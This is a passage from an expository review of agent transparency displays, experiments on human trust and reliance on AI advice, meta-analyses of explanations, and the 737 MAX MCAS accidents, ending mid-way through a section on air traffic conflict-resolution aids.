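The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is the best-known guide to what a transparent display should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory and described it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). In the model, an "agent" is software that pursues goals with some independence. They illustrated the model with a planned interface for one person supervising several air, ground and sea vehicles. The operator calls a play, the software works out which vehicles to send and how, and the operator decides whether to accept the plan.

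At level 1, the display shows what the plan is. A map shows the chosen vehicles and their routes, the goal of the play, each vehicle's fuel and speed, and shading over dangerous areas.

Level 2 adds the software's reasons for choosing this plan. Vehicles that suit the plan better have larger icons, so an operator can see if the software passed over the nearest vehicle because it was a poor fit. A grid of small blocks shows a vehicle's fuel, with the blocks that each task will use in a different colour and a red line at the point where the vehicle must refuel.

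Level 3 adds the software's predictions. A timeline shows when each vehicle will finish, and the display gives the plan's probability of success. Wide margins around a route mean the vehicle's path is uncertain. A colour-coded list rates the information the plan is based on, so the operator can see, for example, that the weather report is old.

Unlike Endsley's levels of situation awareness, the SAT levels need not build on each other. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to raise workload, though less so if the software did calculations the operator would otherwise have to do. They expected transparency to lower trust when it revealed that a planner was unreliable.

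### Adding reasons and uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on a similar task. Participants acted as an operator sending different kinds of uninhabited vehicles on missions. For each mission, the agent recommended a top plan and a second choice. Every participant used three versions of the display. The first gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its uncertainty.

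The researchers measured correct use, which meant following the agent when its top recommendation was right, and correct rejection, which meant overriding it when that recommendation was wrong. According to the results quoted by the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14%, but correct use by only 2%, which the researchers did not count as an increase. Participants' ratings of their trust rose with transparency, but their ratings of workload did not.

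The gain in correct rejection matters most for safety because it means people caught more of the agent's mistakes. Later experiments have mostly not reproduced this gain.

### A clearer view, but no more errors caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports one of these experiments, which tested 131 students at the University of Western Australia. In each of 200 missions, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed between missions, and conditions such as rain could alter a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

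In half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores. If the Recommender had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful student could see the mistake.

The fuller display helped students accept correct recommendations but not reject wrong ones. Among students who saw no confidence information, acceptance of correct recommendations rose from 85% to 91% with the fuller display, while rejection of wrong ones stayed almost the same, at 72% and 73%. In 100 missions with 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones, these students would accept about 68 correct recommendations instead of 64, and reject about 18 wrong ones with either display.

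The researchers used signal detection theory to separate good judgement from a general readiness to agree. It combines the proportion of correct advice accepted, $H$, and the proportion of wrong advice accepted, $F$, into two measures:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Bias, $c$, is more negative for someone who agrees more readily. With the fuller display, average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, so students were better at telling right advice from wrong. Average bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39, so they also agreed more readily.

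Part of the benefit may have come from sparing students arithmetic, since the fuller display gave them adjusted scores that they would otherwise have had to calculate from the map. This would explain why they also decided about a second faster. It could also explain why they caught no more errors. When the Recommender was wrong, the scores on its graph were wrong too, so a student who compared the scores without checking for a missing symbol would have found support for the bad advice.

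In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the same students took 14 seconds per mission and chose correctly 84% of the time. They were faster with the Recommender, and chose correctly about 82% of the time with the simpler display and about 86% with the fuller one. This comparison is rough because practice may also have helped them, but it suggests that the advice improved speed more than accuracy.

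### Why a confidence label did not help

About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the researchers made sure the labels were accurate. The labels produced no overall improvement with either display.

Students did use the confidence labels, rejecting 74% of the wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. In every 100 missions, 20 wrong recommendations had the lower label and 5 had the higher one, so students rejected about 15 of the 20 and 3 of the 5. The total of 18 was the same as for students who saw no labels. The lower label also made students reject more good advice. Most of the advice with that label was right, and the label didn't show which recommendations were wrong.

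Tatasciore and colleagues think an overall confidence rating may differ from the uncertainty information in earlier experiments such as Mercado's, which concerned conditions in the environment. For example, an operator might be told that nobody knows how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. That gives her something to check, whereas an overall confidence rating only suggests how much to doubt the advice. The experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not prove that the type of uncertainty information explains their different results.

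Numerical confidence can also mislead, because people misjudge probabilities near 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds of success rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggested ranges or graphics instead, but said the research on how best to display uncertainty was unclear.

### Letting people choose how much to see

People who look only briefly at the extra information might pay more attention to it if they had asked for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The task was almost the same, with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. The researchers set the level of transparency in some missions, and the student chose it in others.

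Students chose the fuller display in only 41% of missions, although it added no waiting time. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus payment. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate than having either display all the time.

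The fuller display did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in these experiments, even when everyone had to use it. In the first experiment, students switched between the two displays from one mission to the next, which may have kept them from learning to read the fuller one. The second experiment kept the displays in separate blocks. Students using the two displays did not differ in the first block, but those using the fuller one did better in the last. They may have needed practice before the extra information helped. Professional operators would have far more practice, but they might also learn to skip information that is usually correct.

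### What the reviews found

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these two experiments with four earlier ones. On average, fuller displays made people better at telling good advice from bad. People also decided faster and reported lower workload and higher trust. The improvement came from accepting more good advice, as people did not reject significantly more bad advice. This is the most precise estimate for this task, but all six experiments used similar displays and came from one group of researchers. In contrast, an experiment by Adella Bhaskara and others, also on uninhabited vehicles, found that greater transparency led people to reject less of the bad advice and made them worse overall at telling good advice from bad.

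Broader reviews are more favourable to transparency. The National Academies cite a 2022 review of 15 studies in which Christopher Wickens and others found significant support for transparency as a way to reduce out-of-the-loop problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched 1,714 records and found 17 suitable experiments. They reported that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. More than half of the experiments were military, and eight used the SAT model.

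Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each result improved, worsened or stayed the same, and did not calculate an average effect. Two earlier reviews, which covered five experiments each and had two in common, reached less confident conclusions. According to one of them, researchers disagreed about which information belonged at which SAT level, so two displays at "level 2" could show quite different information. A later review by Sargent and others, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite, also links transparency with more accurate use of automation.

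These reviews give good reason to expect a well-designed display to improve average performance, but they are weaker evidence that operators will notice a rare and dangerous error. In the Western Australian experiments, the Recommender was wrong in a fifth or a quarter of missions, and students learned the right answer after each mission.

### The cost in time and workload

Extra information has usually increased workload less than Chen and colleagues expected. Most of the studies that the National Academies reviewed found no rise in perceived workload. Van de Merwe's later work on ships that avoid collisions automatically, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that extra information affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload.

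One exception is a 2019 experiment by Kunze and others, which found that information about uncertainty raised workload, although it also helped people take over from the automation. Other studies found that too much information could harm some operators, depending on their personality. Having to choose the level of transparency raised workload in the first of the 2025 experiments but not in the second.

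The display's small effect on workload may depend on the task. In the vehicle experiments, students made one decision at a time and had nothing else to do, and the display did some of the work for them. Workload ratings also cannot distinguish someone who is coping well from someone who has stopped checking the automation, since both could find the task easy.

### Building the display on a learned model

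In the Western Australian experiments, the researchers planned the Recommender's errors, and the graph reproduced each one exactly. Many other transparency experiments also use scripted agents. With a learned model, the display may not reproduce the errors accurately. Suppose a neural network ignores rain because its training data included few rainy missions, but an attribution method wrongly gives rain some weight. The display would then show a rain symbol, and an operator checking whether one was missing would conclude that the network had taken rain into account.

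Human factors researchers could use XAI's faithfulness tests to check for this fault before any operator uses the display. For example, they could remove the rain from the model's inputs and see whether the recommendation and the display change as they should. They could also repeat the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps.

Work on display transparency can show XAI researchers what operators need to know besides why a system made a decision. Endsley's list of these needs includes what information about the situation the system lacks and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. The second is hard to judge because a model may perform badly in unfamiliar conditions without any sign that it is doing so. Other items can be shown without interpreting a neural network. For example, if a drone's route depends on a three-hour-old weather report, ordinary software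 can display the report's age beside the route, where the operator is already looking.

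## Trust, reliance and the effect of explanations on both

In the Western Australian experiments, the fuller display raised students' trust and their acceptance of good advice, but did not significantly raise their rejection of bad advice. To interpret such results, researchers have to separate how people feel about a system from how they use its advice, and then ask whether each suits the system's abilities. Most of them use a theory from human factors research that is about a decade older than the revival of explainable AI.

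### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. They connect the two using a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions. For example, a nurse who believes that the sepsis alarm has been right all month trusts it, intends to call a doctor the next time it sounds, and calls when it does.

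Other factors can interrupt this sequence. The nurse may trust the alarm but be too busy with another patient to respond, or she may distrust it but call the doctor because the hospital requires her to. Lee and See also list workload, the effort of using the automation and the operator's confidence in her own ability among these factors.

People who generally trust machines aren't necessarily poor at monitoring them. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research.

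### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match a system's capability. One is calibration, the overall match between the two.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a sepsis alarm is right 95% of the time on the surgical ward and 55% of the time on the maternity ward. A nurse who splits her shifts equally between the wards and expects the alarm to be right 75% of the time on both is correct on average, but her trust has no resolution. She will probably doubt too many alarms on the surgical ward and believe too many on the maternity ward.

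Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A nurse's trust has functional specificity if she trusts the alarm's heart rate reading but not its lactate estimate. Her trust has temporal specificity if she trusts the alarm less tonight because a technician has just replaced the sensors.

A hospital could help nurses calibrate their trust in an alarm system by telling them how often it has been right, without explaining any single alarm. To be worth reading, an explanation of a single alarm has to help the nurse tell whether that alarm is wrong, which is more difficult.

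People cannot easily report how well calibrated their trust is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust in a system they had chosen matched its performance. Those who trusted their system more also tended to rate their trust as better calibrated. Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed, and he warns that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration. Someone who trusted a bad system too much might also report that her trust was well placed.

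### Three routes to trust

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on information about its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Methods such as LIME and SHAP give information about process. People can take in any of this information by analysis, analogy or feeling.

Analysis means reasoning from evidence. A nurse might compare a month of alarms with the laboratory results and estimate how often the alarm is right. Analogy means judging a system by its category, reputation or a rule, as when she trusts the alarm because a regulator approved it or a colleague recommends it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect.

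Feeling includes how comfortable someone is while using a system. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge his boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computers separated him from these cues. Lee and See think that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse.

An explanation could raise trust through analogy or feeling, even in someone who has hardly read it. Competent advisers can usually give reasons, so a system that gives reasons resembles a competent adviser. A fluent paragraph or a neatly highlighted X-ray may also be reassuring to look at. Analogy and feeling can raise trust just as much when the advice is wrong. Only analysis requires a nurse to compare the reasons with the patient, and it takes the most effort.

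Applying Lee and See's theory to explainable AI requires separate evidence, because they were not writing about explainable AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people in earlier studies tended to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. This finding fits the theory but doesn't show whether analogy or feeling led people to believe the explanations.

The length of an experiment may also affect how much participants trust a system. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) write in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* that people often assume a new machine is perfect until they see it make a mistake. Participants in a 20-minute online study may still assume this at the end, while a nurse who has used an alarm for a year probably doesn't.

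### Two rates of appropriate reliance

An operator relies appropriately on a system when she follows its correct advice and overrides its wrong advice. Researchers often measure this by counting how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this count includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the advice. They therefore have people answer before seeing the AI's advice, then let them change their answer. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct.

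Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was right and the AI was wrong:

$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}$$

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{keeps her own right answer}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}$$

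Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both.

Suppose someone judges 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a patient has sepsis, and initially disagrees with the AI on 40 of them. Since only two answers are possible, either the person or the AI must be right in each of those 40 cases. The AI is right in 25 and the person in 15.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
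|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer | 15 of 25 (RAIR 60%) | 22 of 25 (RAIR 88%) |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Keeps her own right answer | 10 of 15 (RSR 67%) | 3 of 15 (RSR 20%) |
| All switches to the AI | 20 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Right final answers | 25 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

Explanations raised the number of times the person switched to the AI's answer from 20 to 34. Her accuracy didn't change, but she switched from a right answer to a wrong one 12 times with explanations, compared with 5 times without them. A researcher who measured only agreement with the AI might miss this and call the explanations a success, while measuring only accuracy might suggest that they had no effect. If those errors were missed cases of sepsis, the hospital would have reason to care about the increase even though overall accuracy was the same.

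The AI alone would also have got 25 of the 40 cases right, so the person did not improve on its accuracy in either condition. To beat the AI, she has to reject its advice in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right. She rejects it in 10 cases of each kind without explanations and in 3 of each with them. If explanations had raised the share of right advice she accepted to 88% and left the share of wrong advice she rejected at 67%, she would have got 32 cases right.

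The same explanations could look much better with a more accurate AI. If the AI had been right in 35 of the 40 disagreements, and the person had switched at the same rates as before, her correct answers would have risen from about 24 to about 32. She would have improved because the AI gave less bad advice, while her ability to recognise bad advice stayed the same.

Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures with 200 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw the words LIME identified as most influential. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that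 could easily be due to chance.

This result is better than the one in the invented example because people accepted more good advice without a measurable loss elsewhere. Still, their final accuracy was only about 56% with explanations and 54% without, on a task where people do little better than guessing. Two other experiments differ on whether explanations make people less likely to override wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher AI reliance than lists of features, but lower self-reliance than no explanation, much as in the table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

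### Explanations when person and AI are equally good

Many earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and copying all its answers would have raised it to 87.0%.

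Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

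People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve performance further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people and 50 beer reviews suggests one reason. When the program highlighted only the words that supported its answer, a reader could stop at a positive first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting the words for the opposite answer as well made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but their overall accuracy was lower than with the one-sided version. The researchers then tried an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either.

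One of the study's strengths is that it compares explanations with a confidence score, which is much easier to build. But the participants were not specialists, and the tasks needed only common sense. The finding also concerns average accuracy, so it does not rule out that explanations sometimes help people catch particular errors.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without analysing them, a designer could try to make them think first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time.

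One study tested three forms of cognitive forcing. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. All three groups also received explanations. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still followed some.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a method that helps on average may do little for those most inclined to accept advice unexamined. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) adds that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. That may be a good tradeoff where wrong advice is dangerous and people have time to think.

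To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer before seeing any advice, as one of these designs also does. They acknowledge that measuring it this way may itself reduce overreliance.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. This challenged the idea that people are bound to accept whatever an AI explains. Across five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze.

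An explanation in this task could show the AI's route through the maze. Checking whether the route crosses a wall is much easier than solving a hard maze. On hard mazes, people who saw an explanation followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. On easy mazes, which people could solve without much trouble, the explanation made no clear difference. Overreliance rose when explanations were harder to use and fell when payments for right answers were larger.

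A simple inequality captures the choice. Suppose $p$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $q$ is the chance that a check would reveal this, $L$ is the loss from following wrong advice, and $c$ is the cost of the check, all from the person's point of view. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each right answer earned an extra 12 cents. If a participant thought that one piece of advice in ten was wrong, and that a careful check would always expose it, checking would be worth 1.2 cents per review, and she might reasonably not bother. A nurse has far more to lose from an error, but while she is checking advice she is not looking after her other patients.

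This helps reconcile the experiments. The drawn route lowered $c$ because people could check it without solving the maze. Highlighted words in a beer review did little to lower it, since a reader still had to read the whole review to know whether the highlights were representative. Highlights in a hotel review probably also had a low $q$, because words like "luxury" don't reveal whether the writer stayed at the hotel. Cognitive forcing instead makes accepting advice without thinking slower, so checking takes less extra time.

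Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on Bansal's study, argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because they rarely let people verify its answer. If so, a designer should ask how the operator could check the advice. For the sepsis alarm, the nurse might be shown the original lactate result and the time of the test instead of a SHAP value for lactate, because the nurse can compare these with the patient's chart.

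Easy checking is not enough when the evidence of an error is something missing, because people must also look in the right place. In the Western Australian experiments, someone who knew to look could easily spot the missing rain symbol, but the graph did not help students catch more errors.

The theory could also be used to explain any result, since a researcher can always say that a failed explanation must have taken too much effort to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their fifth study, which adapted a psychological method that measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort. Their mazes were an unusually favourable case, however, because the proof was on the screen, whereas an operator deciding whether to trust a forecast of engine failure may have no proof until the engine fails.

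### What the larger reviews found

The largest relevant meta-analysis is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against either people or AI alone, whichever performed better. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, although it outperformed people alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and reduce it when the AI was better. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

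A hospital that must leave the final decision to a clinician can't use the AI alone, so the comparison with unaided people may matter more there. An average over 106 experiments can also hide a few explanations that work well. But the average agrees with an earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Does More Advice Help?*, that found no significant difference in performance between AI advice with and without explanations.

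In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often insufficient to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Greater effort to verify advice reduced complacency, which supports the theory of checking costs. They also cite a 2017 review in which undue trust became more likely as verification became more complex.

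Romeo and Conti included only studies that addressed automation bias or overreliance, so their sample may overrepresent tasks where people rely too much on automation. They also excluded conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, including Bansal's study.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The experiment did not test explanations, but its size makes it useful evidence about the effect of effort. It also suggests a possibility that the maze studies leave out, that a person may detect an error and still leave it uncorrected because correcting it is tedious.

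These findings broadly agree, but researchers do not yet measure reliance in a common way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and grouped them by three views of what the term means. The studies tested ways of improving reliance, including explanations. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no explicit effect.

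Twenty of the 22 studies used novices. Trained operators might check advice better because they know what a wrong answer looks like, but they might also rely on it more. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Most of the 22 studies also asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, so the results may underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the advice appears first.

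### Where trust ratings and behaviour part

Asking people how much they trust a system does not show whether explanations improve their reliance on it. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people given explanations accepted more good advice, but their average trust was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for people without explanations. Participants with higher trust accepted more right advice but also gave up more of their own right answers, so a rise in trust would not show whether people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

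Sun found a moderate correlation (0.425) between how far people said they would rely on a system and how often they agreed with its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who used the system's explanations more reported slightly higher reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported lower reliance. The evidence may have made people suspicious, or people who were already suspicious may have consulted it more. In either case, a designer who judged a display by how much people said they relied on it could end up favouring explanations over evidence.

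Trust ratings are still useful for other purposes. Operators who distrust a system may switch it off or refuse to adopt it, and an experiment that requires everyone to use the system cannot detect this. Ratings may also reveal a loss of confidence before it changes what people do.

### What each field took from the other

XAI researchers took much of their vocabulary from research on automation. Schemmer and colleagues use Lee and See's definition of trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept of overreliance on language models to Parasuraman and Riley's work on misuse. The two-step procedure behind Schemmer's rates came from psychological research on how people take advice from one another.

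In return, XAI research offers automation researchers a way to measure reliance by comparing each decision with what the person would have decided alone. In the worked example, this reveals more room for improvement than the overall acceptance rate suggests. Suppose the person and the AI were both right in 50 of the 60 cases where they first agreed, and she kept those answers. Without explanations, she then accepted 65 of the AI's 75 right answers, or 87%, but she had already reached 50 of them herself. Of the 25 where she needed the AI's help, she accepted only 15, or 60%.

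The method works better for a radiologist who gives one verdict per scan than for an operator who supervises a process for hours. When an alarm stays silent, there may be no moment to ask a nurse for her own judgement, and asking would draw her attention to a patient she might have overlooked. Ibrahim and colleagues describe another difficulty with language models, whose answers can be partly right. A nurse who accepts a summary with nine true statements and one false one has relied on it both appropriately and inappropriately.

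Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the answer a person would give before seeing the AI's advice from people who have done the same task without AI. For example, one group of nurses could work a simulated shift without an alarm, and another group could work the same shift with it. By comparing the groups, researchers could estimate how many patients the alarm helped nurses find and how many they missed because it was silent, without interrupting anyone.

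## Aviation

Most experiments on reliance give people one piece of advice at a time. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software that pushed the nose down gave the pilots no advice or reasons, while alerts from other systems competed for their attention. This software was conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data, and its designers could have explained everything it did. The accidents therefore show how much an explanation might achieve when it is technically easy to produce.

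### Two flights with a faulty sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to pitch the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. It acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor measured too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). It then moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

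On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people on board. An engineer had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21° too high. The *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns that the wing is about to stall (lose lift). Messages then indicated that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed, and later that their altitude readings did too. The captain's altimeter showed 340 feet when the first officer's showed 570. The instruments also showed the aircraft roughly level and flying fast, which contradicted the stall warning.

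After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain kept raising it. The first officer spent over a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but he could not complete it because it required steady flight. He was also answering the radio. The crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency, and controllers then gave them eight heading changes. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

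Neither the flight manuals nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS. Earlier 737s alerted pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on the MAX this alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which this aircraft did not have.

The night before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. They noticed the aircraft trimming itself nose-down and disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. An engineer had briefed them about the aircraft's earlier faults, which KNKT thought might have helped. They found the right response without an explanation of MCAS, but one crew's success does not show that most crews would have done so.

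On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59° higher than its right. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the captain's displayed airspeed dropped from 170 to 156 knots, while the bar that guides the pilot's pitch moved to 10° below the horizon. According to the NTSB, the crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was later on again, and MCAS activated again.

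Before the second accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered changes to the flight manual. Its emergency directive of November 2018, quoted by Aviation Safety Network, required a procedure for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement. The accident shows that such a procedure can fail to save an aircraft.

### Whether an explanation would have prevented the crashes

Clancey said, without analysing the accidents, that an explanation module would not have prevented them. He blamed the design, certification and training methods used by manufacturers and the FAA, and said that adding automation to an existing system can produce complex interactions with people. Whether he was right about the module depends partly on what it would have shown.

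If the cockpit had displayed MCAS's reason for acting, "Lowering the nose because the angle of attack is too high," the message would have accurately described why the software acted, but the aircraft's angle of attack was not too high. The message would also have agreed with the shaking control column, so the crew might have been more likely to believe the stall warning.

A more useful message would have been "Angle-of-attack sensors disagree by 21°. MCAS is lowering the nose. Use the trim cutout switches." This might have spared the first officer his search for the airspeed checklist. But producing it would have required diagnosing the aircraft's fault, using a second sensor that MCAS ignored, as well as explaining the software's reasoning. A single bad sensor had caused the stall warning, both disagreement messages and the unwanted trim. The NTSB called for diagnostic tools that would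 make failure indications clearer and prioritize them for pilots.

The missing sensor alert might also have led someone to find the bad sensor before the aircraft flew again. KNKT found that without it, the crew lacked valid information about the aircraft's condition. The previous crew also could not report the alert after landing. They reported other faults, but engineers could have corrected the problem only by carrying out the tasks for a sensor disagreement. The alert would have been less useful during the flight itself, because the crew had no procedure for responding to a false angle of attack. At the same 2019 meeting where Clancey spoke, Endsley used MCAS and this alert as her example of transparency. Their positions are compatible, since a display can be worth having even if it would not have saved the aircraft.

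Training could have taught pilots to expect and recognise repeated nose-down trim. The Lion Air captain might then have used the cutout switches, or at least warned the first officer when he handed over control. But pilots would still have had to recognise the failure among several alerts and act before the control forces grew too large.

When Boeing tested the effects of unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor. Pilots in those tests therefore felt the control forces and saw the trim wheel turn, but did not get the stall warning or the disagreement messages. The NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the accident crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would. This supports Clancey's argument that the most important failures happened during development.

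Boeing later changed the software. According to Boeing, MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false angle of attack, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot override it with the control column. On the Lion Air flight, the first change would have kept MCAS off regardless of what the crew knew about it. The crew would still have faced a false stall warning and conflicting instruments, but KNKT judged that their workload before MCAS activated, though high, should have been manageable. Redesign therefore seems the measure most likely to have prevented the accidents. If the software could compare the sensors to produce an explanation, it could also have used that comparison to stop itself.

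### Advice on keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers usually have more time than the MAX pilots had. On long-distance routes under radar control, they must typically keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict-resolution aid predicts when two aircraft will come closer than this and suggests how to prevent it.

For two aircraft at the same altitude on straight courses, the calculation is simple. If $\mathbf r$ is the position of one relative to the other and $\mathbf v$ is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that moment are

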